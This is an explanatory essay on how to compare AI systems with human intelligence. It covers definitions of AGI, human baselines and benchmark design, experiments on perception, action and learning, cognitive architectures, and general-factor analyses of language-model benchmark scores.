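# Human intelligence as combined perception, learning and action, and how to measure AI against it

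## What is being compared when a machine is called human-level

Human-level artificial intelligence is the usual name for a machine that matches people in intelligence. Several of the largest AI companies have made it their goal, mostly under the label artificial general intelligence (AGI). A person in the first week of a new job shows what such a machine would have to match. She reads the instructions, watches her colleagues, and asks someone when the instructions don't cover what she needs. She sends a form to the wrong department, is corrected, and by Friday sends it to the right one. She looks, learns, plans and acts all at once, and each mistake changes what she does next. Researchers mostly test AI differently, by giving a model a few hundred exam questions, one at a time, and using a script to count the right answers. If the count reaches the average of some group of people, someone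 will call the model human-level.

The model in such a test is usually a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and that writes its answers by predicting one small piece at a time. The model runs inside a harness, the software that controls what input the model receives, what information is kept from earlier steps and how the model can act, for instance by running code or searching the web. The exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) points out that human performance has long been the main yardstick for benchmarks, in language tests such as GLUE and MMLU and in games such as Go and StarCraft.

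A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a benchmark, under stated conditions. A comparison class is the people, conditions and resources that the machine is judged against, and it can exist without a baseline. For example, a company can say that its product matches an experienced accountant who has a day to do the work, even if nobody has tested an accountant on the same questions. "Human-level" means matching a stated comparison class on a stated range of tasks, and it has no fixed meaning unless both are stated.

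### Five choices inside the claim

Calling a machine human-level involves five choices, stated or not: which tasks count, which people set the standard, what conditions each side works under, how to combine the scores, and what general conclusion to draw. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews nine well-known definitions of AGI and related ideas and remarks that many definitions leave open even "what tasks?" and "which people?".

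Companies disagree about which tasks count. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three of their formulations: Microsoft refers to human performance "at all tasks", OpenAI to "most economically valuable work" and Google to "most cognitive tasks". A machine with no body could conceivably satisfy Google's wording but not Microsoft's. Cognitive tasks also differ in kind. Fletcher and Khan observe that benchmarks mostly contain well-specified problems, whereas people often show their intelligence when goals conflict, information is missing and nobody has warned them. The new employee with the misdirected form faces these conditions for most of the week.

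Whether a machine is human-level also depends on which humans it is compared with. Experts average about 70% in their own fields on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). A model that scores 60% falls short of those experts but would presumably beat almost any adult stopped in the street, so the same score could count as below human level or far above it. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers often use whichever people are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers.

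The conditions of a test can affect a human baseline as much as the choice of people. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark in which an AI system has to build working AI agents for business uses. It had two people attempt each task, with a soft limit of four hours and the chance to question a simulated client. They could also use a coding assistant that ran Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that produced the machine's scores, so the human baseline is the performance of a person with access to the model under test. This is a sensible standard for an employer, whose staff will have such tools anyway, but a poor measure of what an unaided person can do.

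In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a more recent Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) ask that people and machines get the same instructions, answer formats and tools. They recommend testing the whole system, including the harness (the software around the model), but acknowledge that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on that software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

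How a machine compares with people can depend on how the scores are combined. In *AppSci-Bench*, the machine does worse than the better of the two human attempts on most tasks, but neither side is consistently ahead across the whole set, and a writer could headline either fact. Sometimes the arithmetic alone changes the result. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small unfamiliar games, compares how many moves an agent needs with how many people need. In one of these games, the first level takes fewer than five moves and the sixth takes about fifty. In a simplified case, an agent might need ten moves on a level where people need five, then match people exactly on a level of fifty. Adding up all the moves makes the agent look 92% as efficient as people (55 moves against 60), but averaging the ratios for the two levels gives 75%. *ARC-AGI-3* compares level by level because the long levels would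 otherwise outweigh the short ones.

The remaining choice is how far to generalise from the total, and the way we interpret human exams is a bad guide here. When a candidate passes a law exam, an employer can infer abilities the exam never tested, such as following a conversation or remembering yesterday's meeting. The inference works because human test takers share the basic features of human intelligence, which test designers take for granted. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* warns that nobody can take these features for granted in a machine, so human tests can give misleading results for AI. Fletcher and Khan accordingly read parity in coding or translation as evidence of a specialised competence under well-defined conditions. That seems right for a single domain, but it is less clear what to conclude when a machine reaches parity in dozens of domains, and people were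 still debating this in *Nature* in 2026.

### Performance, ability and the acquisition of skill

Even when all five choices are fixed, a claim that a machine is human-level can refer to its performance, its ability or its skill acquisition. Performance is its result on the tasks it was given. Ability is whatever in the system would produce good results on other tasks of the same sort, including ones nobody has written yet. Skill acquisition is its capacity to become good at something it cannot do now.

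A system's performance on a test can easily be a poor guide to its ability. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet during the test, a high score is evidence of its ability to search rather than its memory. Similarly, if a model's training data included the test questions, its score gives little information about how well it would answer new ones.

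Chess is the standard example of performance without skill acquisition. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so its performance at chess was beyond human level. Legg and Hutter (2007) argue in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had done significant work on it. Deep Blue's strength came from engineering and search directed at one game, whereas Kasparov had learned chess and could learn the changed game too.

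Deep Blue is an easy case, since nobody built it to learn. Language models are harder to classify. A user can explain a changed rule to one and it may well follow the new rule, but Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from the material in their current input. Whether that matches the new employee's learning between Monday and Friday depends on how much of it lasts.

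Most standard intelligence tests for people are what Legg and Hutter call static: they measure what someone knows and how well they solve one-off problems. In a dynamic test, the tester sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each attempt and observes whether the person adapts. Dynamic tests are uncommon because they cost more and are more open to tester bias. With people, a static test is often a fair substitute, because someone who learns well has usually learned a lot. But Legg and Hutter note that it would underrate a person with a great capacity to learn and little schooling. It plausibly overrates language models, which are trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so a high score on knowledge questions doesn't show how quickly they learn.

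Comparing intelligence is difficult partly because performance changes with practice. A young child learns fast but makes mistakes that any adult would avoid, so whether the child is as intelligent as the adult depends on whether we measure performance now or later. Legg and Hutter favor learning as quickly as the problem allows. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet went further and defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills.

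### Four families of definition

There may be no correct definition of intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adopts the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's view that such a definition is never right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory for its scientific purpose. Most claims about human-level machines rely on four families of definition, which differ considerably in what they leave out.

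The oldest standard is whether a machine can pass as human. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with one based on an imitation game: can a judge who exchanges text with a person and a machine tell them apart? The game is attractive because it needs no theory of intelligence. But it covers only what shows in a typed conversation, doesn't measure partial progress, and depends on the judge. Morris and colleagues write that, in practice, the test often shows how easy people are to fool.

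Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that does not refer to humans. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, so a game, a puzzle or a job can count. Their measure is a weighted average of the total reward the agent can expect in each environment that a computer program could describe, with the total in each environment capped at 1. There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Simpler environments, meaning those that a shorter program can generate, get more weight.

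The reason for this weighting is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although a polynomial that continues with 58 fits the four numbers equally well. Legg and Hutter think that an intelligent agent should also answer 10. However, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition.

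Two other gaps matter more for comparisons with people. Nobody can compute the score exactly, and the formula doesn't show where a human would fall. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure only to picture a continuum and places AGI on it informally, at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The paper also argues that because the ideal agent in this theory is a learning algorithm, its proper counterpart is a language model's architecture and training procedure. A finished model is only one product of that procedure. This distinction hardly comes up with people, because the person who has learned is also the one who goes on learning.

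In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's test with an "employment test", which programs pass if they can perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he suggests measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson then loosened the condition to require only the potential to automate economically important jobs. His revised wording appears in *What is AGI?* (2013), a survey of definitions from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI. OpenAI's phrase about economically valuable work is similar.

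Jobs are real work, and they include much of what exam questions leave out. But they exclude whatever people do well without pay, and they change over time, since a new technology often alters how the work gets done instead of taking over a worker's old routine. Nilsson also saw that a thousand special-purpose programs, each built for one job, could together pass a test that only counts jobs. He argued instead for general-purpose systems that could be taught any of those jobs, which makes the standard the ability to acquire skills rather than the number of jobs done.

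Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, proposed by Morris and colleagues, start from human cognitive abilities and rate a system by its performance and generality. A general system is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile and "exceptional" if it reaches the 99th. It must be able to learn new skills, but it doesn't have to perform physical tasks. A general version of Deep Blue that excelled at everything its makers prepared it for but could do nothing else would therefore not qualify.

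The scheme still lacks an agreed list of tasks, as its authors acknowledge. It also sorts systems by breadth into only two classes, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five grades of generality instead.

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so the comparison group changes with each task. An essay is compared with the work of fluent writers of English, and a program with the work of programmers. Hardly anyone matches the median skilled adult in law, programming and Portuguese at once. A machine that met this standard across most cognitive tasks would therefore be well beyond any single person, even though the level is called only "competent".

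In 2026, Burnell and colleagues chose a different comparison group, a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory and social cognition, and propose to place a system on the distribution of human scores for each one. Their sample sets a much lower bar for answering a legal question, but about the same bar for recognising a face. The same machine could therefore get different ratings for the same answers under two papers that one company published three years apart.

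## How perception, learning and action work together in people

Burnell and colleagues rate a machine on ten separate faculties, but people usually use several at once. Someone cooking dinner in a stranger's kitchen has to find a pan, work out how to use the stove, remember what she has already salted and change her plan when she finds there is no garlic. This takes integrated competence, the ability to perceive, learn, plan and act together in pursuit of a goal, including in unfamiliar situations. A machine could in principle match people on all ten faculties and still fail at a task that requires combining them.

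### One turn of the loop

The cook needs a large pan to boil pasta, and that goal directs her attention. She looks at the low cupboards, where most people keep heavy things, and barely notices the postcards on the fridge. She can't see inside the cupboards from the doorway, however hard she looks, so she gets that information by walking over and opening one.

She expected pans and finds plates. Psychologists call the difference between what someone expects and what they then observe a prediction error. In the simplest models of learning, the learner corrects the old estimate by a fraction of the error:

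new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (observation − old estimate)

Suppose she expects the water to boil in ten minutes, as it does at home, and it boils in six. With a learning rate of 0.5, she will expect eight minutes next time. The rate should depend on how much she trusts the observation. If she isn't sure when she turned the stove on, a rate of 0.1 would be more sensible and would lower her estimate only to 9.6 minutes. The formula is a simplification, since one surprise can change many beliefs at once. For example, a cupboard full of plates suggests both that the pans are near the stove and that this household doesn't organise things the way hers does.

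Her revised beliefs change her next action. She now thinks the stove runs hot, so she turns down the heat under the onions before they burn. That changes what she will see and smell a minute later, and the loop repeats. In practice the steps overlap. For example, she listens for the water while she chops.

People's own movements create a problem for perception. When someone turns her head in a kitchen, the image of the room slides across her retinas, yet the room looks still. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed an influential explanation. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of that command to predict how the movement will change what the senses pick up. The brain attributes any change that matches the prediction to the movement, and any remaining change to the world, such as a lid sliding off the counter.

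### What movement contributes to perception

If perception depends on this kind of prediction, people whose vision has been disturbed should recover better when they move themselves than when somebody else moves them. The psychologist Richard Held tested this in the 1950s and 1960s. In a 1958 experiment with Alan Hein, people looked at one of their hands through a prism that shifted everything sideways. Some moved the hand, some let an experimenter move it, and some kept it still. Only those who moved it themselves learned to correct for the shift when marking where they saw the corners of a square.

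Held found the same with whole-body movement. People wearing prisms adapted after walking around but not after an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. They also didn't adapt when they drove the wheelchair themselves, so deciding where to go was not enough. Held concluded that the feedback had to come from the kind of movement people were relearning, in this case walking.

Held and Hein's best-known experiment, published in 1963, used ten pairs of kittens raised in the dark. Each pair spent three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and a mechanism carried the other around by the same amount, so both had roughly the same visual stimulation. The experimenters then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, while the carried kittens showed no sign of telling the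 two sides apart.

In 1970 Hein and colleagues tested whether the carried kittens could see the drop but had got out of the habit of responding to it. They had each kitten walk with one eye open and ride with only the other eye open. On the visual cliff, the kittens succeeded with the eye they had used for walking and failed with the other one. A general habit of not responding would have affected both eyes.

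A more damaging objection is that the carried kittens were bored. Richard Walk and colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens that couldn't walk still learned to judge depth if they had something interesting to watch, such as toy cars racing around a track. Several teams had also failed to reproduce Held's results with prisms, and some found that people could adapt without moving. By the late 1970s most researchers had concluded that moving yourself helps with adaptation but isn't essential. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but passivity is a matter of degree, and Walk's kittens were not very passive, since they could still move their heads and choose where to look as they followed the cars.

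Infants get a great deal of active practice. In a study published in 2012 by the psychologist Karen Adolph and her colleagues, infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* gives a figure of about 9,000 steps a day for toddlers who are learning to walk well, which would take just under four hours at that hourly rate.

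This practice is also very varied. *Variety Wins* points out that no step is ever repeated in exactly the same way or under the same conditions. It tested whether variety helps by training simulated soccer-playing robots on different walking paths, and the robots with more varied training played better. A step count alone can't show how much practice an infant needs. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* acknowledges that nobody knows how much leg movement has to come before walking.

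What infants learn also seems to depend on how they move. Adolph found that babies who have learned to avoid a risky drop while crawling don't automatically avoid it once they start to walk. They have to relearn what they can do on a given surface, because everything looks and feels different when they are upright.

### Planning several actions before choosing one

In the traditional account of action, perception builds a picture of the scene, a central system decides what to do, and the motor system carries out the decision. *How action selection can be embodied* uses the critics' name for this account, the "sandwich model", in which thinking is the filling between perception and action. In 2007 the neuroscientist Paul Cisek offered an alternative, the affordance competition hypothesis. An affordance is an action that an object or place makes possible, such as pulling a handle. Cisek proposed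 that the brain prepares several available actions at the same time, and that these compete until one wins.

According to *The contribution of brain sub-cortical loops*, a circuit linking the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, with the premotor cortex, further forward, specifies the possible movements. These movements compete, and signals from other regions, which recognise the objects and register their value to the person, influence which one is chosen. If the cook's pan is about to boil over, her brain might prepare to reach for the lid and, at the same time, for the stove knob. Her knowledge that the stove heats fiercely would favour the knob.

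The main evidence comes from recordings in monkeys. In an experiment that Cisek and John Kalaska published in 2005, a monkey saw two possible targets for a reach, and a later cue showed which was correct. While the monkey waited, cells in its premotor cortex tuned to each of the two directions were active at the same time. After the cue, activity continued for the chosen direction and dropped for the rejected one. Under the sandwich model, preparation should have begun only after the decision.

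Some brain areas also fit badly into the traditional stages. *Limb apraxia and the “affordance competition hypothesis”* gives the example of the lateral intraparietal area, a small region of the parietal cortex. Different research groups have credited it with controlling gaze, representing space relative to the body, and representing an option's value. These jobs traditionally count as action, perception and decision-making respectively.

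Experiments on people give weaker support. *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* reports that people take longer to start a reach when they have to choose between two targets, but find it easier to stop. It proposes that competing plans weaken each other, so each takes longer to reach the activity level that triggers a movement. However, starting later also gives people more time to cancel, so a model without competition between plans could predict the same result.

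The hypothesis is most convincing for actions that are available right now, such as reaching for one of two objects. It is less clear how it applies to deciding what to cook next Friday, where the options don't correspond to particular movements.

### Newell's complaint about separate experiments

Each of these experiments isolates one mechanism. Allen Newell, a pioneer of both AI and cognitive psychology, doubted that such findings would ever add up to a theory of the mind. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972), a commentary on a set of conference papers he greatly admired, he listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either/or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether mental processing is serial or parallel. He compared this approach to a game of twenty questions in which the questions were never answered.

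In one of Newell's examples, people hear a different series of items in each ear. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items in pairs. Eighteen years and some hundreds of papers after the original explanation, a new article in *Science* offered another, and Newell was confident that it wouldn't settle the matter either.

Newell blamed this partly on people's flexibility. The same person can do the same task by different methods, depending on their goals, what they know and small details of the set-up. An experimenter who doesn't know which method people used can easily misread the results, so he told researchers never to average over methods. If ten people each went suddenly from always wrong to always right, one on the first trial, another on the second and so on, their average score would climb smoothly by ten points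 per trial, although nobody learned gradually. Benchmark scores carry the same risk, since two systems can get the same total in completely different ways.

Newell also complained that psychologists were describing mental operations without describing the control structure, which determines what operation comes next. If a programming language had addition and logarithms but no rules for ordering them, no one could work out what its programs could do.

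He suggested three remedies. Researchers could build models complete enough to do the experimental task themselves. They could study one complex task, such as chess, so thoroughly that every experiment had to fit with all the others. Or they could write a single program that did many different experimental tasks and took in the instructions for each one. As a variation, the program could take a standard intelligence test.

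Newell found a partial example of the second remedy in Donald Dansereau's work on mental multiplication problems such as 17 × 638. Dansereau's model needed values such as the time it takes to move a number in and out of memory. He measured these in separate small experiments instead of choosing values that made the model fit the data, so the model could turn out to be wrong. Each small experiment also contributed to the same theory.

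### From one program to a standard model of the mind

Programs in the spirit of the single-program remedy became known as cognitive architectures. An architecture is the fixed machinery of a mind, to which knowledge about particular tasks is added. Newell already had a candidate for the control structure, the production system, a set of if-then rules that respond to the current contents of memory. A rule for the cook might be "if the goal is to boil water and the pan is empty, fill the pan".

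In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, who had each worked on such architectures for decades, proposed a "standard model of the mind". It collects the assumptions they believed the field had converged on, and it has five main parts.

| Part | What it does | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns signals from the senses into usable content | The cook notices steam |
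| Working memory | Holds the current goal and situation | She is making pasta and the water is hot |
| Declarative long-term memory | Stores facts and experiences | Pasta needs about ten minutes |
| Procedural long-term memory | Stores skills and selects the next step | When the water boils, add the pasta |
| Motor | Carries out movements | She tips in the pasta |

The parts work in a cycle that takes about 50 milliseconds in people. Procedural memory responds to whatever is in working memory and selects one step. The step may change the goal, call up a fact or start a movement, and its result becomes part of the situation for the next cycle. Anything more complicated takes a long series of cycles. Stirring a sauce for ten minutes, for example, takes about 12,000. Learning happens during the same activity, so the model has no separate training phase.

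*Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) objects to the name "standard model" because the analogy with particle physics breaks down, as this model has no comparable symmetry laws to make it predictive. Researchers may also disagree about which elements to include and in how much detail. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord challenge the standard of evidence behind the claim of convergence. Agreement among people who build architectures is weak evidence about brains, especially since Laird and Rosenbloom were both students of Newell's.

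The proposers and a colleague later tested the model more directly. They used brain scans from four tasks to compare the pattern of influence between regions that the model implies with the patterns implied by two alternatives. The standard model fitted better in all four tasks. Its critics might have expected less, but the test included only two alternatives. Modellers also still tend to write the knowledge for each task by hand, whereas Newell wanted a program that would take in the instructions itself.

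### Brooks's whole creatures

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, also wanted to study whole systems, but he thought researchers should begin with simple creatures that could survive in the real world. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he described robots built in layers, each connecting sensing directly to action. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards places it could see in the distance. The robot had no central model of its surroundings, because it could always sense them again.

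Brooks supported this with an argument from evolution. Insects appeared roughly three billion years after life began, and people only about 450 million years after that. He inferred that moving around and reacting to the world is the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can do this. But the time evolution took may be a poor guide to what engineers will find difficult, since language models write competent essays without first being able to move around and react to the world.

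Brooks's approach works very well for some of what the cook does, such as steering around the table or tightening her grip on a wet pan. It works less well for remembering that one of the guests is allergic to nuts, because she can't learn this by looking around the kitchen and has to keep it in her head.

*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepts that researchers might want to study complete agents in real environments but argues that the agents need not be robots. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, where a program can gather information, act and observe the results. Experiments in software are cheaper and easier to repeat than those with robots. Many of today's AI agents work in software environments like these.

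### Three claims about integration

When people call human intelligence integrated, they may mean that perception, learning and action help one another develop, that people use them together, or that intelligence cannot exist without a body. Writers often switch between these claims without saying so, although the evidence for each is very different. All three claims differ from the positive manifold, the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

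The philosopher Jerry Fodor is the usual opponent of integration. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception and the basic processing of language rely on modules, fast automatic systems that each deal with one kind of input and take little account of what the person believes. His best evidence is that visual illusions persist. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. But Fodor held that when people reason or decide what to believe, they can draw on anything they know.

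**The abilities develop through one another.** This is well supported for some skills. The evidence includes Held and Hein's kittens, despite the objection about attention, and the infants who have to relearn how to judge drops when they begin to walk. Hein later reported that kittens cannot acquire visually guided reaching before visually guided locomotion. These results fit poorly with Fodor's view that modules are largely innate, though a system could depend on movement while it develops and still become a module afterwards.

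It looks much weaker as a general claim about intelligence. The mathematician Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one and became Lucasian Professor at Cambridge in 1711. Some children with spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles, never walk, but they generally score in the normal range on intelligence tests. These children can usually still see, talk and use their hands to some degree, just as Saunderson could walk, touch and listen. People can evidently develop the same abilities in several ways, and they can still use the others when they lose one.

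People use perception, learning and action together. Fodor could accept this, since his modules supply information to the reasoning that follows. Brain damage that impairs one ability and spares another might seem to count against it. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner studied D.F., a patient with brain damage from carbon monoxide poisoning. She couldn't say which way a slot was oriented, but she turned a card correctly when asked to post it through the slot. Another patient, H.M., could hardly form new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. He still got better over three days at tracing a star seen in a mirror, though he didn't remember having done it before.

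These cases show that one ability can be impaired while others remain intact, so they are not all a single ability. Healthy people may still use them together all the time. The cases also suggest that losing one ability can severely limit what a person can do with the rest. Someone with H.M.'s amnesia and otherwise normal abilities would presumably struggle in the unfamiliar kitchen, because she would keep forgetting which cupboards she had opened. Her average across ten faculties might look fairly good, but she would still fail to make dinner.

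People can think, and even learn, with hardly any movement. Stephen Hawking did physics for decades while almost completely paralysed, and people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can barely move, can learn to operate a computer through signals from the brain. Hawking's case doesn't show that intelligence can exist without a body, because he grew up with a working body and always had a living one. No human case could show this, since nobody has ever met a person who developed without a body. If intelligence can exist without one, the demonstration will have to come from a machine.

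The claim that people use these abilities together is the most useful of the three for judging machines. A machine doesn't have to acquire its abilities in the order a child does, and an employer or a dinner guest has much more reason to care whether it can use what it has learned while it is still working out the situation.

### What a test would have to include

A test of combined perception, learning and action has to withhold information that the system needs and can get only by acting. If the instructions for a cooking test list the contents of every cupboard, the test can't show whether the system would have looked. The actions also need consequences, so that an early mistake, such as burning the onions, changes the situation the system faces later. And the kitchen has to be new to the system, or it could pass by repeating a memorised routine.

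Partway through, the test should contradict a reasonable expectation, and later success should depend on correcting it. For example, the stove might be twice as powerful as usual, and a later dish might burn unless the cook allows for that. A second visit to the same kitchen, perhaps a week later, would show whether the cook remembered the difference.

Researchers would then need to separate failures to combine abilities from failures of the individual abilities, which they can do by removing one demand at a time. They might tell the system where the pan is so it doesn't have to search, or give it accurate notes on what it has done so far so it doesn't have to remember. Suppose a task needs four abilities and the system succeeds 90% of the time when tested on each one alone. If failures are independent and any one is enough to ruin the task, the system should complete the whole task about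 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If it manages only 40%, failures of the individual abilities don't fully explain the shortfall.

Researchers could add another control based on Held and Hein's kitten carousel. One copy of a system explores the kitchen while a second copy receives the same observations but chooses none of the actions. Both copies then have to cook there. If the explorer does no better, choosing its own actions didn't help it. The passive kittens may have learned less because they were bored, so researchers should check that the second copy is using what it receives.

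The scoring should also cover how the system got its result, given Newell's warning about averaging over methods. One cook might open cupboards at random and another might infer from the plates where the pans are, and both would serve dinner. A record of their actions would show the difference and help predict which cook will cope in a new kitchen. Most of this testing could be done in a simulated kitchen or an unfamiliar game, and a real stove is needed only when the claim is about physical skill.

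## What scores on separate tests say about general ability

Few benchmarks resemble the unfamiliar kitchen. Most of the evidence about machines comes from separate tests, and people treat the set of scores as a measure of general ability. Psychologists have made the same inference about humans for over a century, with considerable success. Whether it works for machines depends on why it works for humans.

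### Why a few tests reveal a lot about a person

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation across a wide range of tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the correlation is 0.5 and a woman does better than 84% of people on a vocabulary test, the best guess is that she will do better than about 69% on a memory test. That guess will often be wrong, but it is better than assuming she is average, and results from several tests improve it.

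Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for many correlations. The largest of these in people's test scores is the general factor, or g, which usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences in performance. It also predicts how well people do at school and at work.

Psychologists disagree about what g is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates psychometric g, a statistical summary of the correlations between test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would cause them. The correlations could exist without such a capacity. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that a general factor would appear if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests happened to share some of them. Abilities may also help one another grow, as when a child who reads well learns more maths from books. An employer who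 only wants to predict exam results can ignore this dispute, but it matters more for machines, because if the correlations come from how children develop, there is no reason to expect them in a language model.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is the standard classification of human abilities. It has three levels, with general intelligence at the top. Below that are about 16 broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, visual processing and short-term memory, and below those are more than 80 narrow ones. According to *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this theory.

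Factor analysis works on differences between test takers, so the list can't include an ability that they all have to the same degree. Practically every adult knows that a cup still exists when it is behind the kettle, for example, so no intelligence test for adults includes a question about it. This gap hardly matters for people, but a machine might lack such an ability and still do well on every test in the battery.

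### Why the same score can mean less for a machine

Measurement invariance is the condition that a test measures the same ability in the same way in two groups, here people and machines. In symbols:

P(score | ability, person) = P(score | ability, machine)

Once we know how able a test taker is, knowing whether it is a person or a machine shouldn't change the score we expect. This condition can fail between groups of people too. If someone who is still learning English takes a maths test full of long word problems, her score partly reflects her English.

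Suppose 80% of competent bookkeepers pass a bookkeeping exam, and so do 10% of other people. Competent bookkeepers are then 8 times as likely to pass as other people. If half of the applicants for a bookkeeping job are competent, a pass raises the chance that an applicant is competent from 50% to 89%.

Now suppose developers train AI systems on thousands of old exam papers, and 95% of the systems that could do the job pass, but so do 80% of those that couldn't. The ratio falls to about 1.2, and a pass raises the chance of competence from 50% to only 54%. The employer learns almost nothing from a machine's pass, even though machines do better than people on this exam.

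A test score can also understate ability. A language model receives text in chunks that often contain several letters, whereas a person sees each letter. Burnell and colleagues cite models' difficulties with spelling as a sign that this process loses information. A spelling test may therefore underrate what a model knows about a word.

Researchers can look for such failures by comparing which questions people and machines get wrong. If a test worked the same way for both, people and machines with equal totals would tend to miss the same questions. But some tasks that people find easy are hard for AI systems, and Burnell and colleagues want test batteries to include them. Giving both the same exam under the same conditions is fair, but it doesn't guarantee that their scores measure the same abilities.

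### Faulty tests and familiar questions

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can lack it even when it isn't used to compare machines with people. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring problems with how benchmarks define the ability they test, choose tasks and score answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance.

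A well-known benchmark can also contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, and a model solves one if its code passes automatic checks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

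Faulty checks make a good programmer look worse, and familiar problems make a poor one look better. The two flaws can also interact. If a check accepts only one particular solution, a model that has seen that solution has an advantage over a model that works out a different, equally good one. Shifting every score by a few points therefore can't correct for these flaws.

Hendrycks and colleagues complain that AI companies sometimes "juice" their scores by training on material very close to the tests. They suggest rewording the questions or substituting similar ones, which should barely change the score of a system that has the ability being tested. Burnell and colleagues prefer private test sets, with an independent party checking both the tasks and the results. Keeping the test private wouldn't have been enough to catch the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified, because someone had to read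 the problems to find the faults.

### General factors in language models

If benchmarks measure distinct abilities in models, factor analysis should be able to find them. One of the first attempts, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Burnell was later the first author of DeepMind's framework.

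Most later studies have found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac took test results for 3,862 AI models from a public repository in March 2024 and removed near-copies, which left 591. All the correlations between their 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the differences between the AI models. Both figures are higher than those for people. They had expected four separate abilities beneath the general factor, but a statistical model with those four abilities failed. They found only one smaller factor, which combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing.

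In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which found one large component in models' scores and a second of borderline significance. The second, "Claudiness", is named after Anthropic's Claude models and describes models that are good at working as agents but bad at vision and maths. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation in scores.

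A strong general factor helps predict how a model will do on a benchmark it hasn't taken. In another analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so a model's coding score predicts its maths score fairly well. These correlations are also why Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the models that took more than one, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test.

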